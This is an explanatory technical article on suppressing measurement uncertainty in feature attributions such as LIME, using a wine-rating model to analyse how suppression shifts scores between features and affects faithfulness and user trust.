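# Suppressing Uncertainty in Feature Attributions: Effects on Users' Trust and Understanding

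## Feature attributions and the uncertainty in them

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one input raised or lowered a machine-learning model's prediction for a single case. Attributions are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who use them. The model being explained is called the predictor, and the simpler model or procedure that produces the attributions is called the explainer.

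Most explainers treat their inputs as exact, but real measurements contain errors that carry through to the inputs' attribution scores. A designer who knows about the error can display it, leave it out, or suppress it. Suppressing it means lowering the scores of uncertain inputs and raising the scores of other inputs to make up the difference. The resulting explanation looks more decisive and users tend to trust it more, which is good only if the predictions are trustworthy.

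*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), which proposed suppression, used a model that rates red wines from 0 to 100 based on five chemical properties. An average wine gets 50. For one wine, the attribution scores were +2.5 for alcohol, +0.9 for sulphites, +0.5 for sulphates, −0.4 for pH and −1.2 for vinegar taint. These add up to +2.3, so the explanation gives a rating of 52.3, slightly above average, mostly because of the alcohol.

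Designers usually draw such scores as a bar chart with one horizontal bar per input. Bars to the right raise the prediction, bars to the left lower it, and longer bars mark inputs that matter more. The chart is called a "tornado plot" because it narrows downwards when the longest bars are on top. It can be read in roughly the same way for a model that outputs probabilities. *Introducing Uncertainty Into Explainable AI Methods* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a class a probability of 0.52, with one input contributing 0.14 of it, so without that input one would expect about 0.38.

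### How an explainer arrives at the scores

If the predictor were itself a weighted sum, anyone could read the scores straight off it. A neural network is not, so the explainer has to approximate. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), does this by trial. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the predictor on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more. It needs only the predictor's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. For a predictor *f* and a case *x*, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

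$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* runs over the altered copies, and π is a weight that falls with a copy's distance from *x*. The squared bracket measures how far the linear model's output is from the predictor's on that copy. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most *K* inputs to have a nonzero weight. Wang and colleagues used λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. They describe this as controlling sparsity, though a squared penalty rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Suppression makes Ω heavier for inputs with a large measurement error.

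After fitting its linear model, LIME scores each input by multiplying the input's weight by its value in the case being explained. The linear model may still be a poor fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the predictor is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method follows a straight line from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature along this line, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature from the reference to the actual input. The resulting scores sum exactly to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs, which LIME does not guarantee.

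### Where the uncertainty comes from

A user looking at a single bar cannot tell why its length might be wrong. There are several possible reasons, with different remedies. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and found that researchers have mostly studied these reasons in isolation.

The main case here is noisy inputs, where the predictor receives a somewhat inaccurate value because, for example, wind disturbs a thermometer or a sensor briefly loses its connection. Suppose the alcohol reading has an error of ±1.0 percentage points and the explainer's weight for alcohol is 3 points of rating per percentage point. A score of +2.5 could be anything from −0.5 to +5.5, so the user doesn't know whether the alcohol raised or lowered the wine's rating. This spread is the attribution uncertainty. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues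 drew many hypothetical readings from the error distribution and computed the attribution for each one.

The spread does not always follow the input error this closely. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, added random noise of increasing size to the inputs of two small neural networks and measured how much the explanations changed. On a table of car data, the spread of Integrated Gradients grew in proportion to the noise, as simple theory predicts. Two other gradient-based methods showed no spread at all for small noise, probably because the slope of that network is constant over short distances. On images of handwritten digits, the spread of the gradient-based methods stayed high however small the noise became. So a narrow range beside a score may reflect the choice of explanation method as much as the quality of the measurement.

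**Limited training data** leaves the predictor poorly determined in regions with few examples, and more accurate measuring instruments do not fix this. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and check how far their predictions disagree. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) compared such estimates with the stability of explanations on four tabular datasets. Where epistemic uncertainty was high, small disturbances to the inputs changed the ranking of the features much more, and the explanations were also less faithful to the model.

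The explainer's own sampling is another source of uncertainty. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports less stable results on artificial data with eight inputs, where a known set of three mattered in each region. Over 100 runs of LIME on one point from each of six regions, the top three features varied from run to run. For some points, LIME also repeatedly selected inputs that mattered across the whole dataset over those that mattered locally. Cutting the sampling width to a tenth restored the correct three inputs for one of those points, which suggests that this second fault came from a setting and that more samples alone would not have fixed it.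 On data about criminal reoffending, however, 50 runs selected nearly the same features every time.

Finally, there may be **several equally good models**. Researchers call a set of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. According to *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), a large set of independently trained models can all give different explanations for the same decision. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing a network's random starting weights generally reduced the agreement between attributions more than reshuffling the training data did. Each explanation may describe its own model accurately, but it is unclear which model to rely on.

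Wang and colleagues set all of these aside except the first. Noisy inputs suit suppression because the error range of an instrument gives the designer a separate figure for each input, and the method needs such figures to decide which scores to shrink. (The similar-sounding "uncertainty attributions", which Schiller, Chiaburu and Zullich evaluated in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), are something else. They divide the uncertainty of a prediction among the inputs, whereas attribution uncertainty is the spread in an ordinary score.)

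### Four displays, and the case for suppression

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the scores. Here is each one for the wine above, whose alcohol reading was uncertain by ±1.0 percentage points.

| Display | Score for alcohol | Spread of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +2.5 | Left out |
| Show | +2.5 | Displayed |
| Suppress | +1.3 | Left out |
| ShowSuppress | +1.3 | Displayed, and smaller than under Show |

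Neither Baseline nor Suppress shows an error range, but only Suppress changes the scores. Baseline gives the explainer's ordinary estimate, which is +2.5 for alcohol, and a user who later learned the error range could add it without changing anything else. For the same wine and predictor, Suppress lowers alcohol to +1.3 and raises sulphites, which the winery had measured without error, from +0.9 to +1.4.

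In the design Wang and colleagues proposed, users can see which readings are uncertain, learn that the system has suppressed some scores, and switch back to the originals, so it is hard to call the method concealment. If a designer dropped the notice and the switch, the result would look exactly like a Baseline display with different numbers.

In *Concerning Uncertainty*, a survey of 46 papers, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) distinguished methods that communicate uncertainty to the user, as Show does, from methods that use it to constrain or modify the explanation, as Suppress does. Other methods use uncertainty to test how reliable an explanation is. They also found that evaluations in this field centre on models, with limited attention to users, which makes the few user experiments, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, more important.

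Wang and colleagues' first reason for changing the scores, instead of simply printing the error range, was psychological. Many people dislike uncertainty, and earlier research on decision-making had found that they cope with it by looking for more information, or by ignoring or denying it. Even data scientists and clinicians, who work with uncertain data all the time, try to reduce it. People who dislike uncertainty may find an error range on every bar a burden, and an explanation that relies less on the doubtful readings may be easier for them to act on. This is a reason to expect users to prefer suppression, but experiments are needed to test whether they make better decisions with it.

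The other reason comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining evidence from several sources. An analyst can use it to discount a source according to how unreliable it is. For example, if a sensor gives 0.8 support to the claim that a wine is bad and leaves the remaining 0.2 undecided, but the analyst considers the sensor only half reliable, the support drops to 0.4. Suppression similarly shrinks the score of a badly measured input.

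The analogy is limited, though. The standard discounting rule moves the withdrawn support to "undecided", which rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the analyst is openly less sure. Suppression instead lets other inputs gain weight. The theory therefore offers a decent argument for giving alcohol less weight, but no obvious argument for giving sulphites more. Wang and colleagues claimed the theory only as an inspiration.

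### Trust, reliance, faithfulness and alignment

Whether suppression helps depends on what one measures, and several of the measures are easy to confuse.

Trust is an attitude, and Wang and colleagues measured it by asking people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that they trusted the system to predict accurately. They asked separately how confident people were in their own decisions, because someone may trust the system and still feel unsure what to do. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. An explanation of a single case bears most directly on trust in a single prediction.

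Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output. It often accompanies trust, but a hurried inspector may follow a system he distrusts, and an inspector who trusts the system may still overrule it on a particular wine. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants, while overreliance means following its output when that output is wrong. A questionnaire can detect changes in trust, but to detect overreliance an experimenter has to include some wrong predictions and see whether people follow them.

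Förster and colleagues note that people under-rely on dependable systems as well as over-relying on poor ones, so higher trust is not good or bad in itself. Explanations are a particular worry because they can make an unreliable output look reliable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a prediction the model is highly uncertain about may convey a false sense of confidence. This applies to ordinary explanations, even when no one has suppressed their uncertainty.

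Faithfulness concerns the explanation and the predictor: how accurately does the one describe what the other does? Wang and colleagues measured it by comparing the explainer's output with the predictor's. This is a reasonable test but a partial one, since an explanation can reach the right total from the wrong parts. Alignment concerns the explanation and the user: how well do the scores agree with what the user already knows about the subject? (The word has nothing to do here with aligning AI systems to human values.)

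A text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model but badly aligned with what people know. The classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset. The explanation seems to have been faithful, and its mismatch with what any reader knows about religion let Ribeiro and colleagues see that the classifier should not be trusted. If LIME had given those scores to words like "God" and "church" instead, the explanation would have looked more sensible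 and the fault would have been much harder to find.

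## How suppression shifts attribution to other features

Wang and colleagues suppressed uncertain inputs by changing one term in the quantity that LIME minimises. The predictor stays the same, so its own rating of each wine stays the same too. Only the linear model that LIME fits to the predictor changes, and the scores change with it. (They also tried retraining the predictor with a similar penalty, which does alter its outputs.)

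### The penalty on uncertain inputs

With suppression, LIME's objective becomes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \sigma_d^2 w_d^2$$

The first sum, which measures how badly the linear model fits the predictor, is the same as in ordinary LIME. In the second sum, *d* runs over the inputs, *w* is the linear model's weight for an input, and σ is the standard deviation of that input's measurement error. The penalty weight λ sets how much the second sum counts relative to the first.

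If the winery has measured an input exactly, its σ is zero and it can have any weight without penalty. A score is a weight times a value, so an error in the value changes the score by the weight times the error. The standard deviation of the score is therefore σ times *w*, and the penalty (the second sum) is the total variance of the scores. The designer supplies the σs, so the fit can reduce this variance only by lowering the weights of uncertain inputs.

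An alcohol reading with an uncertainty of ±1.0 percentage points, for example, has a σ of about 0.61, because Wang and colleagues used ± for half the width of a 90% range, which is about 1.64 standard deviations for a normally distributed error. If the weight is 3 points of rating per percentage point, the score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the penalty is about 3.3λ. Halving the weight cuts the penalty to about 0.8λ. As the weight shrinks, each further cut reduces the penalty less and worsens the fit more, so the weight normally settles above zero.

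The effect of λ depends on the number of copies, because the first sum grows with that number and the second does not. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the ordinary penalty, which treats all inputs alike. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, a λ of 1 gave practically the same explanation as no penalty, and the weights visibly shrank only when λ was around 1,000. Suppression scales the same way, so a designer who sets λ to 1 may see no effect, and halving the number of copies will roughly double the strength of the penalty.

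Suppression also needs a version of LIME that works on the actual readings. By default, LIME for tabular data sorts each input into four bins and gives a weight to being in the same bin as the case. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that this explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into. A small error in the alcohol reading therefore has no effect until it moves the wine into another bin, which may change the whole explanation. With bins, σ times *w* no longer describes the spread of the score. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying each weight by the reading.

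### Why noise leads to this penalty

The same penalty appears if one works out how badly a linear model does, on average, when its inputs are noisy. Suppose the explainer receives *x* + ε instead of the true input *x*, where the errors ε have mean zero and are independent of each other. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\bigr] = (f(x)-w\cdot x)^2 - 2\,(f(x)-w\cdot x)\,w\cdot\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\bigr]$$

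The middle term is zero because the errors average to zero. The last term expands into products of pairs of errors. Products of two different errors also average to zero, because the errors are independent, which leaves only the squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\bigr] = (f(x)-w\cdot x)^2 + \sum_d \sigma_d^2 w_d^2$$

So the expected error on noisy inputs is the ordinary error plus the suppression penalty. Summing this over all the copies gives the objective above, with λ equal to their total weight. This value of λ is a natural reference because it makes the explainer the best linear model for inputs with exactly this much noise. A larger λ suppresses as if the instruments were noisier than they are.

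Wang and colleagues did a version of this calculation in an appendix to prove that noise can never reduce an ordinary explainer's expected error. They wrote the extra term as the sum of all squared weights times the sum of all error variances, which is correct for a single input but too large for several. If alcohol has a weight of 2 and an error variance of 1, and sulphites have a weight of 3 and no error, the noise adds 4 to the expected error, but the appendix formula gives 13. The proof still holds because it only requires that the extra term not be negative, and the objective itself has the right form.

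*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives an older and more general result about neural networks. Programmers sometimes add noise to a network's training inputs because it blurs the data points and makes individual examples harder to memorise. The paper showed that, for small amounts of noise, this is equivalent to training on clean inputs with an extra penalty equal to the noise variance times the squared slope of the output with respect to each input. (Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties on a function's slopes and higher derivatives.) Bishop's expansion also produced a term that depends on the curvature of the network's output, but this term drops out at the minimum if the noise is small.

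A linear explainer's slopes are just its weights, and it has no curvature, so the equivalence is exact for any amount of noise. The other difference is that Bishop used the same noise variance for every input, while suppression uses each input's own. Because of the equivalence, a programmer could suppress scores without changing LIME's objective, by letting the predictor label the clean copies, adding measurement noise to them many times over, and fitting the linear model to the noisy versions.

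The order of those steps matters because, if a linear predictor labelled the noisy copies instead, the best explainer would have the same weights as the predictor, with no shrinkage. The penalty therefore suits an explainer meant to estimate, from a noisy reading, what the predictor would have output for a perfectly measured wine. In real use the predictor also gets the noisy reading, so it is disputable whether a suppressed explanation still describes the predictor.

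### The same shrinkage in ordinary statistics

Statisticians have long known that errors in a measured variable flatten the slope of a regression line. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, which deals with correcting for such errors, the slope one estimates is the true slope multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the true values and the denominator adds the variance of the errors. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the slope comes out at half its true size. Suppression of a single input, with λ at its reference value, multiplies the weight by this same fraction.

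Medical researchers usually treat the flattening as a bias and try to undo it, while suppression introduces it on purpose. Both can be sensible. A researcher who wants to know what lowering patients' blood pressure would achieve needs the slope for their true blood pressure. A clinic that predicts illness from one hurried reading does better with the flatter slope, as long as its future readings are equally unreliable. A suppressed score for alcohol resembles the clinic's slope, but users may well read it like the researcher's, as a measure of how strongly the predictor responds to alcohol.

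### Where the removed attribution goes

Wang and colleagues did not work out how much each of the other inputs gains when one input loses weight. The example below is derived from their objective, not taken from their paper.

Consider a model with only two inputs, alcohol, which is uncertain, and sulphites, which are exact. Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among LIME's copies, and call their correlation there ρ. Suppose that near this wine the predictor is linear, with a weight of β₁ on alcohol and β₂ on sulphites. Dividing the objective by the total weight of the copies gives

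$$(\beta_1-w_1)^2+(\beta_2-w_2)^2+2\rho(\beta_1-w_1)(\beta_2-w_2)+k\,w_1^2$$

where *k* is λ times alcohol's error variance, divided by the total weight of the copies. The best weight for sulphites is the one at which the slope of this expression with respect to *w*₂ is zero. Putting that weight back in and minimising over *w*₁ gives

$$w_1=\frac{\beta_1(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2+k},\qquad w_2=\beta_2+\rho\,(\beta_1-w_1)$$

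The second formula multiplies the reduction in alcohol's weight (the bracketed term) by the correlation and adds the result to the weight of sulphites. Here are the results for β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 1.

| Correlation among the copies | Weight of alcohol | Weight of sulphites |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression, any correlation | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.86 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
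| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.81 |

If alcohol and sulphites are uncorrelated, suppression halves alcohol's weight and leaves the weight of sulphites unchanged. The explainer then fits worse, because sulphites cannot help predict what alcohol would have contributed.

With a correlation of 0.5, copies with a lot of alcohol also tend to have a lot of sulphites, so the explainer can partly replace the unreliable alcohol reading with the reliable sulphite reading. The weight of sulphites nearly triples, although the predictor responds to sulphites exactly as before. Alcohol's weight also falls slightly more than it did without correlation, because replacing alcohol now reduces accuracy less. As the correlation approaches 1, sulphites become a perfect substitute for alcohol and receive the whole combined weight of 2.3.

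With a correlation of −0.5, the weight of sulphites turns negative. High sulphites are then a sign of low alcohol, which lowers the rating by more than the small amount that sulphites themselves raise it. For a wine with more sulphites than average, the display would show a bar to the left where the unsuppressed explanation had a bar to the right. With these weights, any correlation below about −0.29 makes the weight of sulphites negative.

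An input can gain a score even when the predictor doesn't use it. If β₂ is 0 and the correlation is 0.5, sulphites get a weight of 0.57. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that ordinary tabular LIME gives unused inputs a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. With suppression, this guarantee no longer holds once the copies are correlated.

As the penalty grows without limit, alcohol drops out of the explanation and the weight on sulphites approaches β₂ + ρβ₁. This is the textbook formula for omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable and a correlated variable picks up its effect. A moderate penalty produces part of the same bias.

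The formula for alcohol also matches the statistics of measurement error with several variables. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the shrinking fraction still applies there if one conditions on the other variables. In the example, the fraction uses 1 − ρ², the variance of alcohol that remains once one knows the sulphites, in place of the full variance. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that error in one variable can also create apparent effects, contrary to the common belief that it only weakens them. The invented weight of 0.57 for sulphites is such an effect, but here the designer has produced it deliberately.

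With more inputs the calculation needs matrices but follows the same logic. If *S* holds the correlations among the copies and *K* is a diagonal matrix of penalties, with zeros for the exact inputs, the weights are

$$w=(S+K)^{-1}S\,\beta$$

If *S* has no correlations, each weight shrinks separately and the exact inputs keep their original weights. Attribution shifts to other features only because of the off-diagonal entries of *S*.

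### How LIME draws its copies

This makes a setting that users never see surprisingly important. The formulas use the correlation among LIME's artificial copies, which can be quite different from the correlation among real wines.

Standard LIME draws each input separately, so there is hardly any correlation between inputs in the copies it generates. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two inputs may be highly correlated in the training data and leave "no trace" of it in the copies. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) say that, for continuous inputs, LIME samples from a normal distribution with no correlations, centred either on the case being explained or on the average of the training data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) counts ignoring these dependencies among LIME's weaknesses and argues that it can lead to inconsistent explanations.

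A designer who adds the suppression penalty to standard LIME and fits an intercept should therefore see the uncertain scores shrink and the others stay the same, even if the predictor is not linear. Features will be slightly correlated by chance across a few thousand random copies, but at 5,000 copies these correlations are typically around 0.01, too small to move a score noticeably.

Some re-attribution can come from how the programmer set up the regression, even when the inputs are unrelated. Stadler and colleagues include an intercept in the linear model, a constant that absorbs the general level of the predictions, but the linear model that Wang and colleagues wrote down has none. If the copies are centred on an unusual wine and there is no intercept, the weights also have to account for the general level, so a cut in alcohol's weight leaves a gap that the other weights partly fill. In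 the two-input example, with independent copies centred on a wine one standard deviation above average in both inputs, alcohol's weight falls from 2 to 1.2 and that of sulphites rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

To let the other inputs stand in for the uncertain one, a designer has to draw copies that keep the real correlations, for example by resampling similar cases from the data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) tested how much this choice affects LIME without suppression. The predictor was a random forest trained on six features of US census records. For each of 250 people, Burger first fitted LIME's linear model to resampled records of similar people, then shuffled some or all of the columns, which kept each feature's values but broke the links between features.

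Shuffling changed the feature with the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases. Part of that is chance, since drawing a second sample of intact records changed the top feature in 8% of cases. The fit to the predictor hardly changed, with a mean squared error between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. A designer who checks only the fit would therefore have no reason to prefer one set of copies to another, even though the sets give different scores and, with suppression, would shift the removed weight to different features.

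Burger's tests of realism give some reason to keep the correlations between features when generating artificial cases. In a breast-cancer dataset, mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger drew the two independently, 66% of the artificial cases were unlike real ones according to a distance test, compared with 12% when Burger kept the correlation. Keeping the correlation made almost no difference for radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31.

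For the first pair, the formulas above give two extreme results. If the radius is uncertain, *k* is 1 and the copies are independent, the radius loses half its weight and the perimeter gains none. If the copies instead keep the correlation, the perimeter takes over almost everything. The second explanation is arguably better, because the perimeter carries nearly the same information. The case for re-attribution is much weaker at a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5, where the substitute is poor but still receives a noticeable score.

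The shrinkage of a weight also depends on how large the measurement error is relative to the variation among the copies, so the same error shrinks a weight more in a narrow neighbourhood. With λ at its reference value and an error of half a standard deviation, an uncorrelated input keeps 80% of its weight if the copies vary as much as the training data, but only 50% if they vary half as much. A programmer who narrows the neighbourhood to get a more local explanation will therefore also increase the suppression, perhaps without intending to.

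### The wine display

The example that Wang and colleagues used to introduce their method has two uncertain inputs and three exact ones.

| Input | Uncertainty in reading | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | ±1.0% | +2.5 | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Vinegar taint | ±0.2 g/L | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| pH | None | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Sulphates | None | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
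| Sulphites | None | +0.9 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Total | | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.3 |

Both uncertain scores move towards zero. They had opposite signs, so their changes partly cancel, for a net loss of 0.5 points. The three exact inputs then add 0.8 points. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed noticed this kind of adjustment in another wine and described the sulphates score as growing "to compensate".

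Not every exact input becomes more important, however. The score for pH, which the winery measured without error, shrinks from −0.4 to −0.3. Before suppression, alcohol had by far the largest score, followed by vinegar taint. Afterwards, sulphites rank first, narrowly ahead of alcohol, and vinegar taint drops to fourth. A user who asks for the main reason behind the rating would get a different answer, even though the predictor and the wine are the same.

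Wang and colleagues write that "the total amount of attributions is conserved", so that the explainer's output stays close to the predictor's. In this display the total rises from 2.3 to 2.6, so it is conserved only approximately. Rounding could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the rounding errors in the ten scores were quite consistently in one direction. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the scores are "partially reallocated".

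Nothing in the objective keeps the total fixed for an individual wine. In the two-input example, suppression changes the total by

$$-(\beta_1-w_1)(x_1-\rho x_2)$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the wine's alcohol and sulphites, measured in standard deviations from the average. The quantity ρ*x*₂ is the alcohol content one would guess from the sulphites alone. So the total stays the same only if the alcohol reading happens to equal that guess. If the reading is higher, and alcohol raises the rating, the total falls, and if the reading is lower, the total rises.

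This behaviour makes sense for a method that treats the alcohol reading as unreliable, since it moves the explanation towards what the other inputs suggest. But the effect is largest for unusual wines, where the alcohol reading carries information that the other inputs lack. The correction helps if the reading is wrong, but if the wine really is unusual, the explanation hides what makes it unusual.

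The rise in the total is also a clue to how the display was produced. If the copies were independent and the other inputs were only compensating for a missing intercept, those inputs could make up part of the net loss of 0.5 but never exceed it, yet they made up 0.8. Correlated copies could produce such an overshoot, so they are the more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues describe the copies only as samples from the neighbourhood of the case.

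The suppression is also larger than the measurement error alone would suggest. Alcohol keeps about 52% of its score and vinegar taint about 42%. Wang and colleagues set the error of both inputs to half a standard deviation in their user studies. For uncorrelated inputs in a wide neighbourhood, the reference value of λ would then leave 80% of each score, or about +2.0 for alcohol. Reducing alcohol's score to +1.3 would require a λ nearly four times as large, unless the neighbourhood was narrow or the other inputs were good substitutes for alcohol. The gap between 52% and 42% suggests that correlations played some part, since two uncorrelated inputs with equal relative errors should keep equal shares.

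Even on a scale from 0 to 100, a change of 0.3 points can matter, because participants in the user studies had to accept wines rated above 50 and reject the rest, and the wines were on average less than 2 points from that threshold. The overall rating is 50 plus the sum of the scores, so suppression changed the displayed rating along with the bars. For the wine above, the rating rises from 52.3 to 52.6 and the advice is still to accept. For a wine whose scores add up to −0.2, the same rise would turn a rejection into an acceptance without any change in the predictor's output.

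## Whether a suppressed explanation still describes the model

Baseline and suppressed explanations are meant to account for different ratings. Suppose a winery's instrument reads alcohol 0.6 percentage points too high, and the predictor adds 3 points of rating per percentage point of alcohol. The predictor then rates the wine 1.8 points higher than it would have on a correct reading. A Baseline explanation is meant to account for the rating the predictor actually gave, including the extra 1.8 points. A suppressed explanation is meant to account for the rating it would have given without the error. Wang and colleagues discuss this difference themselves.

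Both aims are reasonable. A winemaker who asks why the system gave this wine 52 points wants the Baseline explanation, while a buyer who only wants to know what is good about the wine may prefer the suppressed one. But both explanations use the same bar chart format, so users cannot tell from the bars whether they are seeing why the wine got its score or only what is good about it.

### The predictor still uses the uncertain input

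After suppression, the predictor still adds 3 points per percentage point of alcohol, but the smaller score in the wine display uses a weight of only about 1.6. A user who took this weight to describe the predictor would think that an error in the alcohol reading changes the rating about half as much as it does.

This matters near the threshold of 50. With an uncertainty of ±1.0 percentage points, the alcohol error alone gives the predictor's rating a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A wine that would be rated 52.3 if its alcohol were measured exactly has about a 10% chance of being rated below 50 because of this error. The same calculation with the suppressed figures (a rating of 52.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.95) gives 0.3%.

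Neural networks don't necessarily stop relying on an input when it gets noisier, either. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examined a network that corrects gyroscope readings, with a star tracker as a second source of orientation data. The gyroscope dominated the attributions in every operating regime. When the readings were disturbed, the network's estimated uncertainty rose, but the network kept relying on the same moments in the signal. A suppressed explanation of such a network would show the gyroscope losing importance when its errors did the most damage.

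A designer can assess how input noise affects a predictor's error using only the predictor's inputs and outputs. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that does this for neural networks. For a given amount of noise, it provides a suggested upper bound on the network's mean squared error that holds with high probability. Showing users this bound beside a suppressed explanation would at least make clear that the rating itself has not become any steadier.

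Researchers also use "faithful" for both aims. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied heatmaps that mark which parts of a photograph led a network to its label. When they blurred a photograph of a man with a fish, the network still labelled it "Fish", but the heatmap moved from the fish to the man. They accept that this heatmap shows which parts of the blurred image contributed to the label, yet they call an explanation faithful if it matches the heatmap for the sharp image. In the terms used here, the heatmap on the man is the faithful one, and the heatmap on the fish is better aligned with what people know.

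### Expected Faithfulness Distance

Wang and colleagues measured how well an explanation survives noise with a quantity they call the Expected Faithfulness Distance. It compares the explainer's output on a noisy reading with the predictor's output on the true one, and averages the squared difference over all the errors that the instrument might make:

$$D(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x+\varepsilon))^2\bigr]$$

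*f* is the predictor, *g* the explainer, *x* the true input and ε the measurement error. A lower distance is better. The definition already favours the aim of suppression, because it compares the explainer with the predictor's output on the true input, which neither receives in practice.

They proved that noise cannot lower this distance for a Baseline explainer. The proof follows the earlier derivation of the penalty. If *a* is the gap between predictor and explainer on the true input, *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*), then

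$$D(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\bigr]=a^2+\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot\varepsilon)$$

Without noise, the distance is *a*². Noise adds a variance, which is never negative, so it cannot reduce the distance. If the errors in different inputs are independent, this variance is the suppression penalty. If the errors are correlated, perhaps because one bad sample spoiled two readings, they can partly cancel, but their total effect is still a variance, so the inequality holds.

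A Baseline explanation might miss the predictor's output by 0.5 points on the true reading and give alcohol a weight of 3, with an error of ±1.0 in the alcohol reading. Its distance would be 0.25 without noise and about 3.6 with it. Nearly all of the distance with noise comes from the error in the alcohol reading, so suppression could reduce it a lot.

The result holds on average but not for every reading. If the explanation's total is 0.5 points too high, a reading that is 0.17 percentage points too low happens to correct it. The proof also requires errors that average to zero, because an instrument that always reads high could consistently cancel a misfit. It requires fixed weights too, but LIME fits its weights around whichever reading it receives, so an error in the reading can change the weights if the predictor is non-linear.

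Noise adds error to a Baseline explainer, equal to the variance term, but this does not show that suppression helps. A suppressed explainer reduces the variance term by lowering the weights, but lower weights usually increase *a*², because the explainer then ignores some real differences between wines. Suppression reduces the total error only if the variance term falls by more than *a*² rises.

### The wine simulation

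Wang and colleagues tried this on 1,599 red wines with five features each. They added random noise to two of the features, at 0.3, 0.5 and 1 standard deviation, and compared the distance with and without suppression. They knew the original values, so they could calculate the distance exactly, which a winery with one doubtful reading cannot do.

Suppression did not reduce the distance for every wine. It was more likely to do so for wines whose Baseline explanation was poor, and too large a λ made the explanations worse than they were before suppression.

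The noise level alone goes some way towards explaining the second result. Consider one noisy input that is unrelated to the others, in a linear predictor that the Baseline explainer copies perfectly. Let *s* be the error in standard deviations of the input, and let *r* be the share of its weight that the input keeps. Averaged over all wines, the distance is proportional to

$$(1-r)^2+r^2s^2$$

The first term is the real variation that the explainer now ignores, and the second is the noise that still gets through. The formula gives these figures for the three noise levels in the simulation (they are derived here and are not results from the paper):

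| Error in the reading | Best share of weight to keep | Reduction in distance at that share | Share below which suppression does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 standard deviation | 50% | 50% | None |

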